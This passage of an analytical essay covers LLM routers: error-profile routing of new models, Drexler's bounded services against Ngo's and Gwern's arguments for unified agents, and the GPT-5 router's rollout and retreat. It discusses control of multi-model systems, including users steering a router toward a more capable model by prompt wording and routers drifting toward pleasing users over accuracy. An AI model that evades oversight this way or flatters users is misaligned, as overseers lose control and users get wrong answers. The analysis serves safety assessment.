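Many routers can't use a model that is added after they are trained. The one that Agarwal and colleagues built for eight LLMs has no output for a ninth, so it can't pick a new model, however good, until a developer collects new graded answers and retrains the router.

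Jitkrittum and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, avoid this by changing how the router represents a model. Instead of learning facts about particular models, their router describes every model by its errors on a set of test prompts. Like other clustering routers, it sorts prompts into groups with similar embeddings and stores each model's error rate in each group. For a new query, it finds the nearest group and picks the model with the lowest value of

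error rate + λ × cost

To add a model, the developer runs it on the test prompts and stores its list of error rates. The router needs no retraining.

In this invented example, an operator has been using models A and B and adds a new model, C.

| Model | Error on arithmetic | Error on law | Error on programming | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 15% | 1.00 |
| B | 40% | 45% | 50% | 0.05 |
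| C (new) | 12% | 50% | 45% | 0.20 |

With λ = 0.2, model C scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 on arithmetic, while A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.41. The router therefore immediately starts sending arithmetic questions to C. It keeps sending law and programming questions to A because C's errors there outweigh its lower price.

A second version of the method can place a query partly in one group and partly in another. A question about income tax might count as 70% arithmetic and 30% law, which gives C a predicted error rate of 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 50% = 23.4%. A small function trained on the results of earlier models sets these percentages, which also apply to new models.

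Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that both versions estimate the best possible routing rule, and they derive a limit on how much worse the estimates can be. In their experiments on public benchmarks, the method routed effectively among more than 30 LLMs that were absent from its training data. This is a weaker test than routing among models with new abilities, because a model can be absent from the training data and still do nothing that earlier models could not.

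A small router can recognise a better model by counting each model's mistakes on test prompts. It doesn't need a large network or the ability to answer the prompts itself. The matcher that Wu and Lu built for their orchestrator works on a similar principle.

#### What the test prompts leave out

The more test prompts a router has, the more precisely it can estimate a new model's performance. Suppose there are 400 prompts in 20 groups of 20, and a model's true success rate in one group is 70%. The measured rate will typically be off by about ten percentage points, so the router could easily fail to identify a model that was five points better than the rest. Reducing the typical error to two points would take 525 prompts per group, or 10,500 in all. At one cent per answer, testing a new model would then cost $105 instead of $4.

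More prompts would not help if they covered the wrong subjects. A new model might be the first that can reliably read old handwritten land records, while none of the test prompts involves handwriting. The router would then place a question about such a record in some other group and rate the new model by its errors there. If those errors were average, the router might never send the model a land record, and the operator would collect no evidence that the model is good at them.

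Cohen and Levinthal describe the same trap in firms and call it "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a field may miss the signs that the field has become important, and so see no reason to resume. Catching up also becomes more expensive over time. They add that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to value it properly.

A router's operator can escape this more easily than a firm can. The system could send a small random share of queries to models the router would not have picked, then grade the results. But this works only if someone can tell whether the new model read the land record correctly.

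### Who supplied the judgement?

In the method of Jitkrittum and colleagues, the router's knowledge of the subject comes from graded test prompts, for which someone wrote the questions and worked out the answers. The router stores a summary of how each model did on them, much as a school league table summarises exam results without containing any history or chemistry.

Other routers also rely on outside judgement. The Microsoft router uses known correct function calls, and *RouteLLM* uses people's votes and GPT-4's verdicts. The Conductor also depended on graders, because its training rewarded plans that led to a known right answer.

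The source of the training labels limits what the router can learn. An answer key can cover only questions that someone has already solved. Votes record what people prefer, which may be a confident tone. A strong LLM can judge open-ended answers cheaply, but it may fail to recognise an answer better than its own. Suppose a new model gives a correct proof that skips some steps. If the judge can't fill them in, it may mark the proof as wrong, and the router will learn to avoid the better model. Cohen and Levinthal's problem then applies to the judge instead of the router.

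One reading of these results is that routers don't need to understand the work they assign. A router compares some numbers and picks a model, and the choice is often good even though nothing in that calculation resembles a manager's grasp of the work. On this reading, the need for understanding described in theories of the firm is a human limitation rather than a general rule, because a program can use the track records of models without the knowledge of a field that people need to judge those who work in it.

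The other reading is that the graders supplied the understanding beforehand, and the router applies their judgments to similar queries. Similarly, a receptionist who knows no medicine may send patients to the right doctor by using a good list of which doctor treats which complaint, but someone with medical knowledge had to write that list.

If routers need no understanding, they should keep working on queries unlike any that the graders saw, but if they depend on past judgements, they should do worse on them. The *RouteLLM* routers struggled with exam questions until Ong and colleagues added graded exam questions to their training data. This supports the view that routers depend on past judgements, because only the judgements available to them had changed.

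The same routers also worked on new pairs of models without new grades, which partly supports the first reading. But this worked because they already had grades for similar questions.

The second reading therefore fits the evidence better. Routers can still save resources, because one judgement can serve many queries. In the 1,000-query example, the router saved 11.4 units per query compared with always using the strong model. Running both models on 5,000 training queries would take 105,000 units, and the router would save that much after about 9,200 queries.

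Grading can cost far more than running the models. If a call to the strong model costs one cent, those 105,000 units cost $52.50. If an expert charges $1 to write a reference answer for each training query, the answers cost $5,000. The router would then have to handle nearly 890,000 queries to recover these costs. Most of that money pays for the experts' knowledge of the subject, though the finished router contains hardly any of it.

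Answer keys for subjects such as arithmetic or law are the part of a coordinator's knowledge that takes the most work to produce, but they also last the longest. Models' scores are the easiest part to replace, though they lose their value as soon as the operator stops using those models. When a provider releases a new model, the operator only has to run it through the same questions, provided that the questions still resemble what users ask.

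Relying on judgements made in advance works best when the same kinds of decision recur. A router chooses from the same few models thousands of times, so past results are a good guide. An orchestrator with a new project may need a plan that nobody has graded. It can still draw on another kind of advance preparation, the knowledge its base model gained in pretraining. But that knowledge is general, and the orchestrator must contain it when writing the plan, whereas a router can leave most of the subject knowledge with the graders.

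### Where the comparison with firms fails

A developer can test a new LLM on thousands of questions in an afternoon and repeat the test the next week. A firm can't test an engineer or a gearbox supplier this way. An engineer would not take hundreds of exams before each new assignment, and a gearbox may run for years before a fault appears. Managers have to judge from interviews, reputation and small samples of past work, so their own understanding of the field matters a good deal.

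Knowledge also moves between firms less easily than between AI systems, where a developer can copy a trained router in seconds. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm can't quickly acquire absorptive capacity by hiring people or buying another company, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and needs, which people learn only by working there.

The copied router may still lack local knowledge. If a company's customers use unusual product names or ask questions that no benchmark contains, grades from elsewhere will be a poor guide. The company then needs to grade a sample of its own queries, and its employees may have to explain rules they have never written down. Such unwritten knowledge is a problem for every model in the pool as well as for the router.

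Coordinating models also differs from managing people in the incentives involved. Employees may hide mistakes to protect their careers, and suppliers may exaggerate what they can deliver, so part of a manager's expertise goes into detecting this. A model has no career to protect, but the company selling it has an interest in good test scores. The company can train the model on questions from public benchmarks, or replace the model without changing its name. An operator can guard against both by keeping the test prompts private and repeating the tests, without knowing how the model works.

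Testing every option is much less practical when models have to work together. Testing seven models separately on 400 prompts takes 2,800 answers. If an orchestrator can call any of the seven at each of five steps, there are 16,807 possible sequences, and testing them all on the same prompts would take more than 33 million calls. Training can avoid most of these trials, as TRINITY's did with at most 40,000 runs. But it can only reward combinations that occur in those runs, and the tasks must be short enough to repeat thousands of times. The gearboxes had also worked for twenty years before a larger engine revealed what two of the engine makers no longer knew.

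## Does a narrow coordinator make the whole system narrow?

A router with a few thousand trained parameters can pass a request to a model that writes software or searches the web, so nobody can infer the combined system's abilities from the router's limits. Eric Drexler's proposal, which Richard Ngo was answering, contains the fullest argument that AI built from limited parts would still be safer than a single general agent.

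### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI could do every kind of human work, at or above human level, without anyone building a single general agent. He instead expects "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some would coordinate other services, and some would develop new ones.

Drexler's main example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. Broad knowledge of history, psychology or engineering would improve the result, and Drexler considers such knowledge safe because training for both quality and efficiency would direct all of it to translating. A service in his sense can therefore be large and know more than any person, even though its task is limited.

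Drexler thinks work can be divided because knowledge falls into clusters. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations, and people can learn these separately because each depends little on the others. Running the plant is another task, and he says it has only limited overlap with the specialists' knowledge, so on his view a coordinator is one more specialist. Two of the aircraft engine makers lost the ability to integrate gearboxes after they stopped keeping up with gearbox technology, which is awkward for this view.

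He also cites a translation network in which a managing component sends pieces of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. But because all the parts of this mixture-of-experts model learned together inside one network, it is weaker evidence that separately built services can work together.

Drexler proposes matching tasks with services through a "task space" in which similar tasks lie close together. The system would call the service nearest to each new task, much as a nearest-neighbour router does with queries. A task's embedding would reflect the kind of task, its subject, the form of the output, and practical conditions such as how soon the answer is needed. Drexler points out that the search takes little compute, since an algorithm from 2017 could find 100 near neighbours among more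 than ten million embeddings in milliseconds.

Some tasks will not fit any existing service. For these, a slower and broader service would train a new model, and Drexler adds a further layer of AI research systems that could search for new designs and training methods. This resembles a cascade because each layer is broader and needs more resources than the one before it. As in most cascades, the last layer needs the most general competence.

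Drexler accepts that the whole system would be general, writing that such an integrated, extensible collection of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". He rejects only the assumption that general intelligence must be a unified agent. So even on his account, narrow coordination would not limit what the system can do. At most, it would help keep the system from acting as one agent with goals of its own.

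### The pressure to build an agent anyway

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One of his reasons is that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services all need to follow instructions, reason about causes and keep track of a long document, a developer will probably find it more efficient to build one model that can do all three. This has largely happened with LLMs. Router pools consist mostly of general-purpose models, and even the "specialists" in Lee's table of task types are general models that scored best on one type of question.

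In his later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler concedes that LLM technology has diverged far from anything he anticipated, but holds that his abstract model still fits "quite well". He is partly right, because companies sell general models by the call, and many calls are for bounded jobs such as translating a letter. These jobs are as limited as Drexler wanted, but nothing limits the models to them.

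Ngo also argues that Drexler's approach needs services whose roles people can specify or at least understand, while systems that learn their own internal divisions tend to perform better. The evidence from orchestrators is mixed. TRINITY and the Conductor both learned how to combine models, yet the plans and instructions passed between those models are ordinary text that a person can read. Finding out why the coordinator chose one model over another is much harder.

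Firms may also remove the people who keep AI services apart. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on another's execution of it, the firm has little reason to keep her between them. Without her, the two may become one system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

Gwern makes the economic argument in more detail in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only gives people information to act on, while an "agent AI" acts by itself. If human approval takes up half the time of each financial trade, a firm that makes everything else instantaneous can trade at most twice as fast. A competitor without human approval doesn't have this limit. Customers also want results more than advice, as when drivers ask for a good route because they want to reach their destination.

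Gwern adds that agents should also be better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to gather, which parts of a problem to examine and how long to compute should get more from the same resources. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

Drexler's main reply is that the pressure is weaker for strategic decisions than for quick tactical ones. Quality matters more than speed in strategy, and a system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He expects senior decision makers to keep that choice for themselves. This is plausible for a company's five-year plan, but less reassuring for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps a day, none of which looks strategic. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

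The two positions are also less opposed than they seem. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as writing that he assumes, rather than debates, the importance of concerns about agents. He offers services as a way to get the benefits of general AI without relying on a general agent, but having such services doesn't stop anyone from building one.

Recent products suggest that Gwern was right about the direction. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI introduced "dots" in September 2026. These always-on agents work towards a user's goal between conversations, and each has its own cloud computer and access to the apps the user connects. Users still define what a dot may do without asking, so people remain partly involved.

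### Where a router fits

A router is already an agent by Gwern's distinction, since it calls the model it has chosen without asking anyone, but it is a very limited one. A router that can only choose among eight models cannot send an email or buy more computing power. Its goal ends with the current query, so it has no long-term plan to protect from interference. Where a table of task types works as well as a trained router, a person can read the whole coordinator in a minute. These are advantages over the kind of overseer that worries Ngo, which could use the services under it to pursue its own goal.

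None of these advantages applies to the models that the router calls. In most cascades the last stage is a general frontier model, so the system still has general competence even if the coordinator doesn't. How much this matters depends on the models in the pool, as two invented examples show.

#### Specialists behind a table

A freight company has four programs. One turns scanned forms into text, one translates shipping documents, one assigns customs codes from a fixed list, and one estimates arrival times. A table shows which program handles each type of file, and everything else goes to a clerk.

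In this example, a narrow coordinator and a narrow pool make a narrow system. The table adds no abilities, so an inspector can learn what the system can do by testing the four programs. If the company lets the programs pass work to one another in chains of up to three steps, the inspector has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 chains to consider, which is still manageable.

The drawback is that the clerk has to deal with anything the table doesn't cover, such as a supplier going bankrupt while three containers are at sea. A competitor with a general agent might need fewer clerks, which is the second half of Ngo's dilemma.

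The company could also lose the safety of this design without changing the table, for example by replacing the translation program with a general LLM prompted to translate. The entry would still read "translation", but it would now describe only the job the company gave the model. The model could do far more, and the inspector's earlier tests would no longer cover it.

#### A chatbot that escalates to an agent

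An online shop uses a cheap chatbot to answer customer questions. When the chatbot's confidence is low, it passes the request to a general agent, which runs on a frontier model and can read accounts, send emails and issue refunds.

A customer writes that her lamp arrived broken and that she is moving abroad on Friday. The chatbot makes only one yes-or-no decision, which is to escalate the case to the agent. The agent works out that a replacement would reach her old address too late, finds a courier that delivers to the new one, and pays for the shipment.

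The share of requests that a narrow component handles is a poor measure of how narrow the whole system is, because the remaining requests can carry most of the risk. Out of 1,000 requests, the chatbot answers 950 and escalates 50 to the agent. Suppose that 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and each mistake costs $20. The expected loss from those answers is 950 × 0.05 × $20 = $950. If one escalation in 1,000 leads to a serious error that costs $50,000, such as refunding every customer, the expected loss from the 50 escalations is 50 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $2,500. The agent then accounts for 72% of the expected loss while handling 5% of the requests.

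Escalating fewer requests would reduce this loss, though perhaps not in proportion. The requests that still reached the agent would tend to be the most unusual ones. A narrow coordinator can make a system use its general agent less often, but the agent can still do everything it could do before whenever it receives a request.

Some commercial products already work somewhat like this. Since September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason through harder questions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

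### The router in GPT-5

The best-known router in public use is the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model that answered most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and the user's stated wishes. A user could ask for the reasoning model by typing "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models took over.

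OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were measurably correct. The first two measure satisfaction, which may differ from accuracy. Users may switch to the fast model when they have to wait for an answer to an easy question, but they may not notice when a fluent answer is wrong. So training over millions of conversations could push the router's choices towards whatever pleased users, even though the router had no goal beyond the current message.

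Outsiders can't tell whether this happened. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture and the training data among the details OpenAI did not disclose. A coordinator with two options is simple in principle, but outsiders could not inspect this one as they could a table.

Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that after GPT-5's launch, users resented losing control over which model they got, and some suspected OpenAI of misleading them. Developers complained of worse performance. Many users also missed older models that OpenAI had withdrawn, which had little to do with routing. Jiaxuan You, who studies model routing at the University of Illinois, believed that the system sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and joined their answers, producing subtle contradictions, but he could not confirm it.

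OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing. It also raised usage limits and brought back GPT-4o, the main earlier model. Soon afterwards it let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, Sam Altman expected most users to want Auto.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and Go subscribers, who then got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. OpenAI said it wanted to give users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports instead that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because people cared more about speed than answer quality.

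That account is second-hand, but if it is right, the router failed commercially even where it correctly recognised hard questions. Router benchmarks usually measure accuracy and cost, but rarely how long a person waits, which may matter more than either for a casual question.

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu as "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, by the end of October 2026 the automatic setting was not available to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web. They use a slider to choose how much ChatGPT thinks. Business customers can still let ChatGPT add thinking automatically when they select the fastest level.

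For subscribers who select GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol now works at every level except the highest, Pro, which uses GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5 that it planned to combine its fast model and its reasoning model into one, and for these users it has largely done so. The remaining choice is mostly how long the same model should think.

This fits Ngo's prediction that developers will merge services that need the same faculties. It fits Gwern's prediction less well, because OpenAI gave people back a decision that software had been making. But usage limits still trigger automatic switches. When a subscriber to the $200 plan uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, the system switches them to GPT-5.6, and it needs only a counter to do this.

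OpenAI has added a more ambitious kind of coordination. Since October 2026, GPT-6 Pro has been able to run several agents at once on different parts of a task. Users can follow each agent's progress, but OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the system divides the task.

### What a safety argument would have to show

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it treated the reasoning model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and added extra safeguards, including always-on classifiers and monitors. OpenAI called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It was right to apply the label to a model in the pool rather than the router. The router offered no protection against misuse of that model, because users could reach it by including four words in a prompt.

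More generally, people can write inputs that sway a router's choice, so a safety argument should assume that any request may reach any model in the pool. Whoever makes the argument has to test the most capable model directly, with all the tools and permissions it will have in use. Average results for the whole system are not enough, because in the online shop, for example, they would come almost entirely from the chatbot's answers.

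Whether the whole system is narrow also depends on what its models remember. A router forgets each query after choosing a model, but an agent like one of OpenAI's dots keeps working on its goal after the conversation ends. If a router can start such an agent, the router's lack of long-term goals is little reassurance about the system.

Combinations of models need their own tests. In a system like TRINITY, a model might behave well when tested alone and still do harm by following a bad plan written by another model. The coordinator is unlikely to prevent this, because it learned which choices lead to correct answers and has no training in recognising harmful plans. Its limited knowledge may make it less dangerous, but also makes it a poor supervisor, so something else has to supervise the models.

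Finally, the argument no longer holds once the pool of models changes. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), OpenAI scheduled both models in GPT-5's original pair to leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after their launch. Some routers, including the one Jitkrittum and colleagues designed for unfamiliar models, can start using a new model without retraining. An operator could then add a far more capable agent to the pool without changing any of the coordinator's trained parameters.
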